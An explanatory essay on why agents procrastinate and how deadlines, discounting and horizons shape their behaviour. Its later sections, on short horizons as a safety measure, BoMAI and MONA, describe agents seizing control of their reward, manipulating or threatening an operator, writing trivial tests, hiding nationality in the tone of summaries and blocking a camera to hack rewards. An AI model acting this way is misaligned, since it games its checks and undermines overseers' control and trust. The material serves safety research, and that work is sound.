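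## Removing incentives to procrastinate

An agent can procrastinate even after the designer removes every reward for stalling. At each step, it plans to do the task on the next one. One cause is a discount function under which today's best plan is no longer the best tomorrow.

### Time consistency

Discounting is time-consistent if an agent that chooses the best plan now has no reason to change it later unless it learns something new. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) illustrates time-inconsistent discounting with a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today. If the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366 days, many would wait for the larger sum. But if they could choose again on day 365, they would face the original offer and take the million.

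Exponential discounting, the usual kind with a constant factor γ, rules out this reversal. The larger sum is worth 1.1γ times the smaller one whether the payments are a day away or a year away, so the agent makes the same choice both times.

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward delayed by t has weight 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.2 per day, $1.1 million tomorrow is worth about $0.92 million today, so the agent chooses $1 million today instead. It prefers the larger sum, still paid one day later, only when the smaller one is more than five days away. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which the economist David Laibson popularized, is simpler. Immediate rewards count in full, and rewards t steps away are multiplied by βδᵗ, with β below 1. If β = 0.5 and δ = 1, every future reward counts half. Economists call this extra weight on the present "present bias".

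Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind if a reward's weight depends only on its delay. In *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to agents whose discounting changes as they age. Such an agent is time-consistent if, at any later time, the weights it gives to future dates are its original weights for those dates multiplied by a single constant. They also showed that an agent that nearly meets this condition has little to regret about its later changes of plan.

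A fixed deadline meets the condition because the date on which rewards stop counting never moves. A planner that always looks ten steps ahead fails it because that date moves forward with every step. Suppose the planner earns 10 points for finishing a task and 0.1 points for each step before that. Its best ten-step plan is to wait nine steps and then finish. One step later, the best plan is again to wait nine steps, so it never finishes. If the deadline were fixed at step 10, it would finish at step 10.

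Hyperbolic discounting can also come from uncertainty about risk. Fedus and colleagues describe a 1998 result by Sozou for an agent that faces a constant risk of the run ending but does not know how large it is. If its belief about the rate λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, its chance of surviving to time t is

∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt).

But an agent with this belief should learn from having survived. After s days, Bayes' rule replaces k with k/(1 + ks). In the stranger's example, k falls from 0.2 to 0.0027 by day 365, and the agent still prefers to wait one more day for the extra $100,000. The reversal happens only if the agent restarts the same hyperbola every day. A designer who wants hyperbolic weights can avoid the reversal by measuring time from the start of the run and including the elapsed time in the agent's input.

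### Agents that always start tomorrow

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, produced this kind of procrastination in AIXIjs, a browser-based simulator. Their agent had an exact model of its environment. At every step it could either take 4 points immediately or move towards a reward of 1,000 points, which required six such moves in a row.

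With hyperbolic discounting at k = 1.8, the agent planned at each of 200 steps to take the 4 points now and begin the six moves on the next step, so it never began them. It scored 792 points, compared with 33,000 for an agent that always went for the large reward. With exponential discounting, the agent never departed from its previous plan at any γ tested.

The published settings do not fully explain this result. With weights of 1/(1 + 1.8t), starting at once is worth 1,000/10 = 100 points, while taking 4 points first and starting one step later is worth 4 + 1,000/11.8 ≈ 89, so the agent should start at once. If the weights are squared, starting at once is worth 10 points, starting one step later is worth 11.2, and never starting is worth about 5. The agent then delays at every step and never starts, which is the worst of the three outcomes. The experiment shows that a planner can behave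 this way, but its value of k is not a reliable guide to when one will.

An agent that foresees its changes of mind can do better. In a 1999 example by the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, a student must spend one of four Saturdays writing a report and miss that week's film. The films get better each week, so the loss from missing one rises from 3 to 5, 8 and 13. The student gives future losses half the weight of immediate ones.

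| Student | Writes the report on | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Saturday 1 | 3 |
| Biased, expects to keep to the plan | Saturday 4 | 13 |
| Biased, foresees the bias | Saturday 2 | 5 |

The student who expects to keep to the plan compares a cost of 3 today with 5/2 = 2.5 for next week, and waits. She waits on the next two Saturdays for the same reason. The student who foresees the bias works backwards. She knows she would wait on Saturday 3, because 8 is more than 13/2 = 6.5. Waiting on Saturday 2 would therefore delay the report until Saturday 4, and since 5 is less than 6.5, she writes it on Saturday 2. Lattimore and Hutter treat this kind of foresight as a game between the agent and its later selves.

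Language models can imitate such biases. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate human-like decisions in four tasks, including O'Donoghue and Rabin's, and trained other agents on those decisions. They report that the agents reproduced well-known findings about people. A designer who trains an agent on human decisions may therefore train in present bias too. The study doesn't show that a model procrastinates over its own work, because the aim was to simulate people.

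### The Procrastinator's Peril

Procrastination can also arise when every part of an objective is time-consistent. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses between work and play at each step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

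| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Work forever | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 = 3.18 |
| Play forever | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But at the next step the agent faces the same four values, so it plays again. If it makes a new plan at every step, it plays forever, which is the worst outcome in the table.

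The reason is that play loses value with delay much faster than work does. Seen from the first step, the two rewards are worth:

| Step on which the agent acts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | **0.50** | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Work | 0.30 | **0.27** | **0.24** | **0.22** |

At step 1, the agent sees playing on step 2 as a mistake, but at step 2, play is again worth 0.50 and work 0.30. Foresight alone does not help, because playing now always gains 0.2 if the agent's later choices don't depend on what it does now.

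Now suppose a deadline forces the agent to start work after three plays. It still plans to start on the next step each time, so it uses all three plays. By its own preferences on the first step, that outcome is worth 0.875 + 0.729 × 3 = 3.06. The deadline recovers most of the loss, but only because it comes early:

| Plays allowed before work must start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
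| Value | 3.20 | 3.18 | 3.06 | 2.91 | 2.05 | 1.00 |

With four plays allowed, the agent does worse than if it had never played at all.

Pitis proves that objectives with different discount factors cannot generally be combined into preferences that follow expected utility, stay consistent over time, and rank two policies equally whenever every separate objective does. Expected utility and the equal-ranking rule together make the combined value a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights. Consistency over time then requires the combined discount factor to equal each objective's own, which is impossible if those differ.

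His remedy is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the example, the weights after one step are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent works on step 2 and every later step, as it planned. The reward is now non-Markovian in the original state, but the agent needs only one extra number per objective in its input. When the discount factors are constant, as they are here, a step counter can replace these numbers.

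This gives the first step's preferences control over the whole run, which Pitis considers a serious drawback if the people the agent serves change their minds. One compromise is to reset the weights every N steps, so the agent plays once in each block of N. Another is "historical discounting", which mixes the inherited weights with the current ones. Pitis tests it on an agent whose preference shifts over ten steps from playing constantly to playing once every ten steps. When the agent keeps 90 per cent of the inherited weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. By the first step's preferences, this is worth 3.11, compared with 3.20 for full commitment and 2.64 for none.

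Using one discount factor for both objectives is simpler, but it changes the agent's preferences. At γ = 0.9, playing forever is worth 5 and working forever is worth 3, so the agent consistently plays forever. To make the agent work instead, the designer would have to cut the reward for play below 0.3.

### When there is no best time to stop

An agent can postpone a task forever even if its preferences stay consistent over time. Suppose there is no discounting, and an agent that hands in its work after n steps earns n/(n + 1) points. It earns 0.5 points after one step, 0.9 after nine and 0.99 after ninety-nine. No best plan exists, because waiting one more step always raises the reward, but an agent that never hands in its work earns nothing.

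A deadline at step N removes the incentive to procrastinate, because the best plan is then to hand in the work at step N. A small penalty for each step also works. If the penalty is 0.01 points, the agent stops after nine steps, because the tenth would add only 0.009. The designer can also tell the agent to accept any result within 1 per cent of the maximum, a threshold it reaches after 99 steps.

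### The procrastination paradox

Waiting raises the reward in this example, but in the procrastination paradox an agent has an argument for waiting even though it gains nothing by it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of advanced AI, published the paradox in a short report by Eliezer Yudkowsky. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists the report.

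*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that wants someone to press a button at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case its successor, an identical agent, faces the same choice on the next step. The agent reasons that if it does nothing, its successor will either press the button or find a sound argument that someone will press it later. It concludes that someone will press the button either way, so it can do nothing. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

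The agent's argument for waiting is flawed because the agent trusts its successor too much. To accept the successor's arguments without checking them, the agent needs the principle that whatever the successor can prove is true. If both use the same logical theory, this principle implies that the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the agent's argument relies on a theory that can prove anything.

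Without the principle, the agent can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. But it also can't approve a harmless change to its own code if the new version would still make decisions by proof. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In one, each agent uses a slightly weaker theory than its predecessor and trusts only theories weaker than its own. An agent whose theory starts at level 7 can hand the decision to a successor seven times. At level 0 it can no longer justify waiting, so it presses the button by the eighth step. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because it also limits the agent to seven changes of its own code.

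The other way to avoid procrastination allows any number of handovers, but the agent may trust its successor's proofs only when they concern what holds at every time and a program can check each case. "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" meets this condition, but "someone eventually presses the button" does not. Claims about discounted rewards also meet it, because events after a late enough date can change the total by only a known, tiny amount. Discounting also gives the agent a direct reason to press the button now.

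Replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough to remove the incentive to procrastinate. The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes agents that have to press a button only if they are not certain that a later agent will. If all of them are certain, none has to press it, and their beliefs are still consistent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time, and the Löbian obstacle does not apply to such agents. But they still need a reason to act at some definite time.

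One commenter on the reflective-oracles post objects that the argument for waiting is a chain of inductive steps with no base case. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in any ordering of successors that must end, someone presses the button. Another commenter doubts that it is reasonable to demand correct answers to infinite decision problems, since so many reasoning systems fail on them. The reply is that a person sees at once that the button must be pressed now, so a formal system that fails to reach that conclusion has not captured how people reason.

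A deadline mostly removes the incentive to procrastinate, because at the last step the agent can no longer leave the task for later. But the agent has to know when the deadline is. Suppose a coding agent works in sessions and leaves a note to run the security tests "next session". If it never learns which session is the last, each session can pass the job on, even though the project is finite. If an attempt can fail, the agent also needs to start before the last step. When each independent attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success, starting one step earlier leaves time for a second attempt and raises the overall chance from 90 to 99 per cent.

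### What one deadline repairs

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, start from a story by the economist George Akerlof, who kept putting off sending a parcel. Sending it costs c, each day of delay costs x, and the sender counts today's costs b times as heavily as future ones. Waiting one more day looks better whenever

(b − 1)c > x.

Suppose sending the parcel costs c = 10, each day of delay costs 1, and b is 1.2. Then (b − 1)c is 2, which is more than the daily cost, so the agent waits every day. With a deadline on day 30, it sends the parcel that day at a total cost of 40, compared with 11 on day 1. A deadline on day 3 reduces the total to 13. The designer could instead raise the daily cost above 2, and the agent would send the parcel at once.

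As with stalling, the deadline doesn't remove the reason for the delay, which matters most when the task gets harder with time. If b is 2 and the effort needed to finish grows by 50 per cent per step, the agent always prefers to finish on the next step, because the effort then seems only 1.5/2 = 0.75 times as great as the effort of finishing now. After ten steps, the task takes about 58 times as much effort as at the start. Kleinberg and Oren prove that whenever present bias multiplies effort exponentially in this way, the task contains a large copy of Akerlof's problem, a long series of choices between finishing now and waiting.

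An agent that starts at the last moment also needs a good estimate of how long the work will take. People tend to underestimate this, so Stojcheski and colleagues' to-do list model multiplies users' time estimates by 1.39. By that figure, someone who leaves exactly ten hours for a job they estimate at ten hours will finish about four hours late.

### One final deadline or several interim ones

A single deadline can also lead a biased agent to give up. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who has three weeks to do two projects. Each week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Completing the course is worth 16 units to her, and she counts everything in the future at half its value.

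In week 1 she does nothing and plans to do one project in each of weeks 2 and 3. In week 2, doing one project now and one later has a perceived cost of 4 + 4/2 = 6, while leaving both until week 3 has a perceived cost of 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so she leaves both. In week 3, doing both projects has a cost of 9 and she still values the reward at only 16/2 = 8, so she drops out, having wasted two weeks of effort.

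If the instructor requires the first project by the end of week 2, the student does one project in week 2 and one in week 3 and completes the course at a total cost of 9. Raising the reward to at least 18 would also get her to finish, but she would do both projects in the last week at a total cost of 11.

Experiments with people give interim deadlines mixed support. In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that students who had to write three papers for a course often chose early deadlines for themselves, even though late papers lost marks and they could have made all three due on the last day. Students whose instructor set evenly spaced deadlines got better grades. In a second study, on proofreading, people with evenly spaced deadlines did best, those who set their own came next, and those with only a final deadline did worst. In a field experiment published in 2020, Alberto Bisin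 and Kyle Hyndman also found that students wanted to set their own deadlines, but the deadlines did not appear to raise completion rates.

Dividing up a task can help even if nobody enforces the parts. Halpern and Saraf (2023), in *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, show that when a task is on the cheapest route to the goal and the designer can split it in two, the first part should contain

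(b − 1)/(2b − 1)

of the work. For b = 2 that is a third. A task that costs 9 then becomes parts of 3 and 6. Before starting, the agent perceives a cost of 2 × 3 + 6 = 12, and before the second part it perceives 2 × 6 = 12, compared with 18 for the undivided task. Two equal halves would start with a perceived cost of 13.5, so an easy first part works better. The student who dropped out would have finished if she could have done the last week's work in two such sittings, because 12 is less than the reward of 16.

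As a task is split into more parts, the agent's behaviour approaches that of an unbiased agent. Halpern and Saraf assume that splitting a task adds no work, which is often false for a software agent that has to reload its files and notes each time it resumes.

Choosing which options to remove is harder in larger tasks. Kleinberg and Oren show that an agent may start a task only because it plans to take an option that it will never use. A deadline that removes that option can stop the agent from starting. Halpern and Saraf report later proofs that it is NP-hard to find a set of options that gets a biased agent to the goal, or to divide a fixed reward among intermediate steps so that the agent gets there. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

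An agent without present bias gains nothing from having fewer options, and a firm interim deadline can make it fail. Suppose a job has two parts, each of which takes one, two or three days with equal probability, and the whole job is due after four days. An agent that starts at once finishes on time with probability 6/9, or 67 per cent. Adding a firm two-day deadline for the first part lowers this to 5/9, or 56 per cent, because the agent now fails when the first part takes three days and the second takes one. If the designer controls how the agent discounts, it is therefore better to make the discounting time-consistent than to add interim deadlines.

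If the designer can't change the bias, they can set a small penalty for missing an interim deadline instead of failing the student. In the student's case, a penalty of p at the end of the course raises the perceived cost of leaving both projects to week 3 from 5.5 to 5.5 + p/2. If p is more than 1 point, she does the first project in week 2. With p just above 1, a student who falls ill that week loses little more than a point and can still complete the course.

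## Deciding what should count after the deadline

An agent with a fixed deadline has no reason to care what state it leaves things in, because nothing that happens after the deadline can change its return.

### Working backwards from the end of a shift

Suppose a robot operates a machine for an eight-hour shift. While the machine is in good condition, the robot can run it normally or run it hot. An hour of normal running earns 6 points, and an hour of hot running earns 9 but leaves the machine worn. A worn machine earns 2 points an hour until the robot spends an hour repairing it, which earns nothing.

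Backward induction finds the best policy by starting at the end of the shift, where neither condition is worth anything, and working back one hour at a time. The table shows the most the robot can still earn after each choice, with the better choice in bold.

| Hours left | Good: run normally | Good: run hot | Worn: repair | Worn: keep running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | **9** | 0 | **2** |
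| 2 | **15** | 11 | **9** | 4 |
| 3 | **21** | 18 | **15** | 11 |

With two hours left, running the machine hot earns 9 points in that hour and only 2 in the last, while running it normally earns 6 and then 9. Running normally is also best in every earlier hour, so the robot runs the machine normally for seven hours and hot in the eighth. This earns 51 points, compared with 48 for running normally all shift. The next shift has to start with a repair and earns 45, so the owner loses 3 points on that shift and on every later one.

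The effect can start long before the last hour. Suppose the robot can also spend an hour oiling the machine, which loses 6 points of production but adds 1 point to every later hour. Oiling raises the robot's total only if more than six hours remain afterwards, so the robot has a reason to do it only in the first hour of the shift, even if the machine will run for years. The hopping robot dived at the end for the same reason, since what happened to it after the deadline didn't count.

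### Four remedies

A **terminal value** is a reward for the state in which the run ends. In the table, a good machine is worth 6 points more than a worn one whenever at least two hours remain, so 6 points is the right terminal value for a good machine if another shift follows. A terminal value above 3 points stops the robot from running the machine hot in the last hour. Partial-episode bootstrapping similarly uses the agent's own estimate as the terminal value.

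The designer has to estimate what every lasting effect is worth, which is difficult. If the terminal value for the machine's condition leaves out the oil, the robot has no new reason to oil the machine. The value can also be too high. If normal running has a 5 per cent chance of wearing the machine, a terminal value above 120 points makes the robot stand idle in the last hour. The robot can also game the measurement. If the designer judges wear by temperature, the robot can run the machine hot for most of the hour and cool it with a fan before the reading.

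With a **required final state**, the designer doesn't have to decide how many points that state is worth, but the requirement allows no compromise. With the same 5 per cent risk, the robot can guarantee a good machine only by staying idle for the last hour, which gives up 6 points to avoid an expected loss of about 0.3. Requiring a good machine in 95 per cent of shifts would let it work. An agent can also meet the requirement in a way that harms something the designer forgot to list. For example, a robot that must finish with its battery at 80 per cent might take the charge from another robot's battery.

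With a **rolling horizon**, the robot makes a new plan every hour and always looks the same distance ahead. A two-hour horizon is enough to keep it from running the machine hot, because there is always another hour in which the wear would matter. With a one-hour horizon, it runs the machine hot immediately and then leaves it worn forever. Oiling looks worthwhile only once the horizon reaches eight hours. Replanning takes computation at every step, and the agent may keep postponing its work, like the ten-step planner in the previous section. It can also benefit from actions whose damage takes longer than the horizon to appear.

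A longer horizon doesn't always help. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two three-step paths, one earning 91 points in total and the other −91. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the good path, and one that looks two steps ahead takes the bad one. This would happen if the rewards were 1, −10 and 100 on the good path and −1, 10 and −100 on the bad path.

With a **random end date**, the robot can't predict which hour will be the last. Running hot gains 3 points now but loses 6 if another hour follows, so the robot avoids it as long as the shift is more likely than not to continue. A one-in-eight chance of ending after each hour keeps the average shift at eight hours and acts like a discount factor of 7/8, so oiling is worthwhile at any time. But one shift in eight lasts only an hour, and 12 per cent last more than 16 hours.

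A narrower range of end times is more practical, but it brings back part of the problem. If the shift is equally likely to last 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 hours, a robot that reaches the tenth hour knows it is the last and runs the machine hot. And if the robot can tell when the end is near, perhaps because the operator puts on a coat, the end time is no longer random to the robot.

### Short horizons as a safety measure

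A robot that has no reason to oil its machine late in the shift also has no reason to acquire anything that is useful only after the shift. This can be an advantage, because an agent that maximises reward over a long period may benefit from collecting money, computing power or influence over the people who set its reward. These help with almost any goal.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for doing its job. It could instead spend 20 steps gaining control of its own reward, and then earn 5 points per step. Over T steps, doing the job earns T points and taking control earns 5(T − 20), so taking control earns more only if the episode lasts more than 25 steps. A designer will rarely know these numbers, and a more capable agent might need fewer than 20 steps to take control.

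*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical agent that combines a short horizon with physical isolation. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0.

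BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. That reward is already fixed by the time BoMAI's words can affect anything outside the room. Since rewards are never negative, BoMAI also gains nothing by getting the operator to leave early.

This argument has a gap, because BoMAI has to learn how its rewards arise. Its experience fits both a model in which the reward is what the operator enters and one in which the reward is what a certain memory cell contains. An agent that believed the second model might persuade the operator to start an outside process that later tampers with the cell.

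Cohen and colleagues therefore assign lower prior probability to models that need more memory to predict events during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's prior weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that treats it as frozen until the door opens.

They call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode cause. Their theorem is that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI uses only benign models from some episode onwards. The proof and the setup rest on these assumptions:

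- The models BoMAI considers include a true model of the world, and the policies it considers include that of a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.

The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to build, since it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it. There is little evidence for the second. Cohen and colleagues found that memory use increased with the size of the environment among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard.

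The theorem also gives no guarantee about any particular early episode. For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still relies on informal claims about these episodes.

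Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart human control, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in sufficiently capable ones. They propose that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously.

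### MONA: one-step optimisation with an overseer's foresight

BoMAI can still plan within an episode. Farquhar and colleagues go further and train an agent to optimise one step at a time. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), gets its foresight from an overseer, who predicts how useful each action will be later. The agent chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

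The approval acts as a terminal value for a one-step horizon. If the overseer gives the machine-running robot 6 points of approval for leaving the machine in good condition, then normal running earns 6 + 6 = 12 and hot running earns 9. The robot therefore runs the machine normally, even though it plans only an hour ahead.

MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that combines two or more steps. The objective for each step leaves out later rewards, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick that earns reward later. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments.

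A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had prompted both models to start out as bad programmers.

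**Loan decisions.** The same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. In the artificial data, the correct answer always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best fair policy averaged 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application. The same change made no difference to the MONA model, which scored about 0.4.

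In Camera Dropbox, an agent in a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for twice the reward. A one-step agent with good approval did the intended task, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well. When they made the camera harder to block, agents could have longer horizons without hacking the reward.

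These experiments use the same rewards for both training methods, so they isolate the effect of the horizon well. But they are small, with only two steps in each of the two language-model tasks, and the researchers designed all three environments to have a tempting multi-step trick.

The approval has to be a prediction rather than a measurement of what happened. In one version of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the result of its decision as approval. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality returned. The same problem can arise if an overseer relies on a very accurate forecast, because the forecast may include the gains from a trick the overseer has not noticed.

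In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) examined what happens when the approval is imperfect. In the original data, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5 per cent of cases and MONA in none. Heath then replaced the exact approval with approval from a program that had learned from examples. The best agent did no hacking, but it completed the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent for the original MONA agent. Heath's agent had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original, so it may have avoided hacking simply because it had not learned to do much. Most settings were also run only once.

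### Objections to relying on a short horizon

Drastic action can increase an agent's reward before the deadline. A short horizon removes the incentive only for actions that would take longer than the horizon to increase reward. The agent also loses no reward for damage that appears later. BoMAI's design avoids this problem by sealing the room, but the agent could still threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that the threat would not be credible, because BoMAI could carry it out only through the operator, who could do nothing after leaving. This reply works for an operator who recognises the threat and stays calm.

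MONA has no sealed room, so its protection depends on the size of each step. In the coding task, the model could still cheat within one step by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

**A trained agent may have goals that extend beyond its current episode.** BoMAI calculates the plan with the highest reward for the current episode, so its goal is part of its design. Most current agents are neural networks, and training them on short episodes rewards behaviour without directly setting a goal. A network could behave well in every episode while pursuing a longer-term goal. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that training would create, and that a model might still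 hack rewards for other reasons. Their follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, adds that MONA does not directly address goals that generalise wrongly from training. MONA may help indirectly by making models less likely to hide their reasoning.

Rohin Shah, who worked on MONA, gave a partial reply in a June 2026 interview, *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*. Developers were then training models on tasks that lasted a week at most, and Shah expects such training to teach models to seek short-term reward rather than develop ambitious long-term goals. His prediction about how this training generalises becomes less reassuring as the tasks get longer.

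There is some evidence that MONA can remove tricks an agent has already learned, as well as steer it away from discovering them. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues started training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. But a habit learned in a small grid is much simpler than a lasting goal in a language model.

Useful long tasks need foresight, which the overseer can supply in MONA. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would earn after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. With ideal approval, the agent finds the best policy. But it cannot learn a plan whose value the overseer fails to foresee. Their example is Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a mistake. A MONA agent would probably never learn to play it.

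Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025, in which they thought developers could detect and fix reward hacking in other ways. That advice looks weaker now, because Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways.

Developers also have strong reasons to lengthen horizons. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), models that run for a long time can solve hard open problems, but their persistence gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI found failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed and suspended access. It then built new tests from those failures, worked on the model's alignment over long tasks and added monitoring.

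## Giving language-model agents a time budget

People who give an agent a long task often set a time budget in the prompt, such as "spend an hour on this". This works only if the agent can tell how much time has passed and its training has given it a reason to act on that information.

### Showing the remaining time

A language model has no internal clock, so it has to infer the time from what it reads. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested how much this matters. Two copies of a model had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate and agree on a job offer. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute. A typical message of 93 words took 37 seconds, so the 240-second limit left room for about six messages.

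Agents running GPT-5.1, then the model behind ChatGPT, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations when they learned the deadline only at the start, and in 97 when every message also showed the seconds left. The offers were about equally good in both cases, but the odds that an agent accepted one were more than six times as high when it could see the time. Showing the remaining time also raised the share of deals from 1 to 84 per cent in negotiations with no speech delay and a 30-second deadline, so the delay did not cause the difference.

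The same model reached a deal about 99 per cent of the time when it had a limit of five to nine turns instead of a deadline in seconds, so it could negotiate well under a limit it could count. But the turn limit was also easier to meet, because a long message used no more of it than a short one.

Sehgal and colleagues then tried two substitutes for the countdown. In one, they repeated the total time at every turn without giving the time left. In the other, they told the agent to estimate the elapsed and remaining time itself before each action. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. Deal rates shifted between batches of runs, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

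| Substitute tried | Model | Deadline stated once | Countdown | With the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total time repeated | GPT-4.1 | 40.0 | **68.0** | 47.3 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 2.3 | **23.0** | 6.7 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | **28.0** | 16.3 |
| Agent's own estimate | GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | **70.3** | 55.7 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 1.7 | 23.7 | **35.7** |
| | GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | **35.3** | 14.3 |

Repeating the total time never worked as well as a countdown of the time remaining. Having the agent estimate the time worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1 but slightly worse than giving no time updates for GPT-5-mini. Even without the speech delay, GPT-5-mini reached a deal in only 60 per cent of 360-second negotiations when it had to estimate the time, compared with 95 per cent when it only knew the deadline. Designers should show the remaining time when they can, rather than rely on the agent's own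 estimate.

The countdown significantly raised the share of deals in only five of ten model configurations. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning before each message and ran out of time after very few turns. GPT-5.1 reached more deals with a cue that gave no numbers and warned it at every turn that the deadline was approaching and it should act with urgency. Because that cue is the same at every turn, it would probably make an agent rush from the start of a longer task.

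An agent can also read the clock correctly but fail to act on it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) gave five models notes about an appointment, such as a medical check-up on 6 May. A simulated user then came back one or four months after the appointment and asked how to plan the evening. In 116 of 346 responses with visible reasoning, the model noted that the date had passed and still told the user to prepare for the appointment. When the software stated outright that the date had passed, the number of responses that treated the appointment as upcoming fell from 73 to 0 in 123 matched pairs. The software that runs an agent should therefore calculate the time difference and tell the agent "the deadline passed 12 minutes ago" instead of giving it two timestamps.

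### A reward for using the whole budget

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained a model to work within short time budgets. Their method, Timely-RL, gives the model a timer it can call. If the model finishes at time t and its budget is T, its reward is

- 0, if t > T;
- f, if it finishes in time with a wrong answer;
- f + r + λ sin(πt/2T), if it finishes in time with a correct answer.

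On reasoning problems, f is 0.1, r is 0.5 and λ is 0.4.

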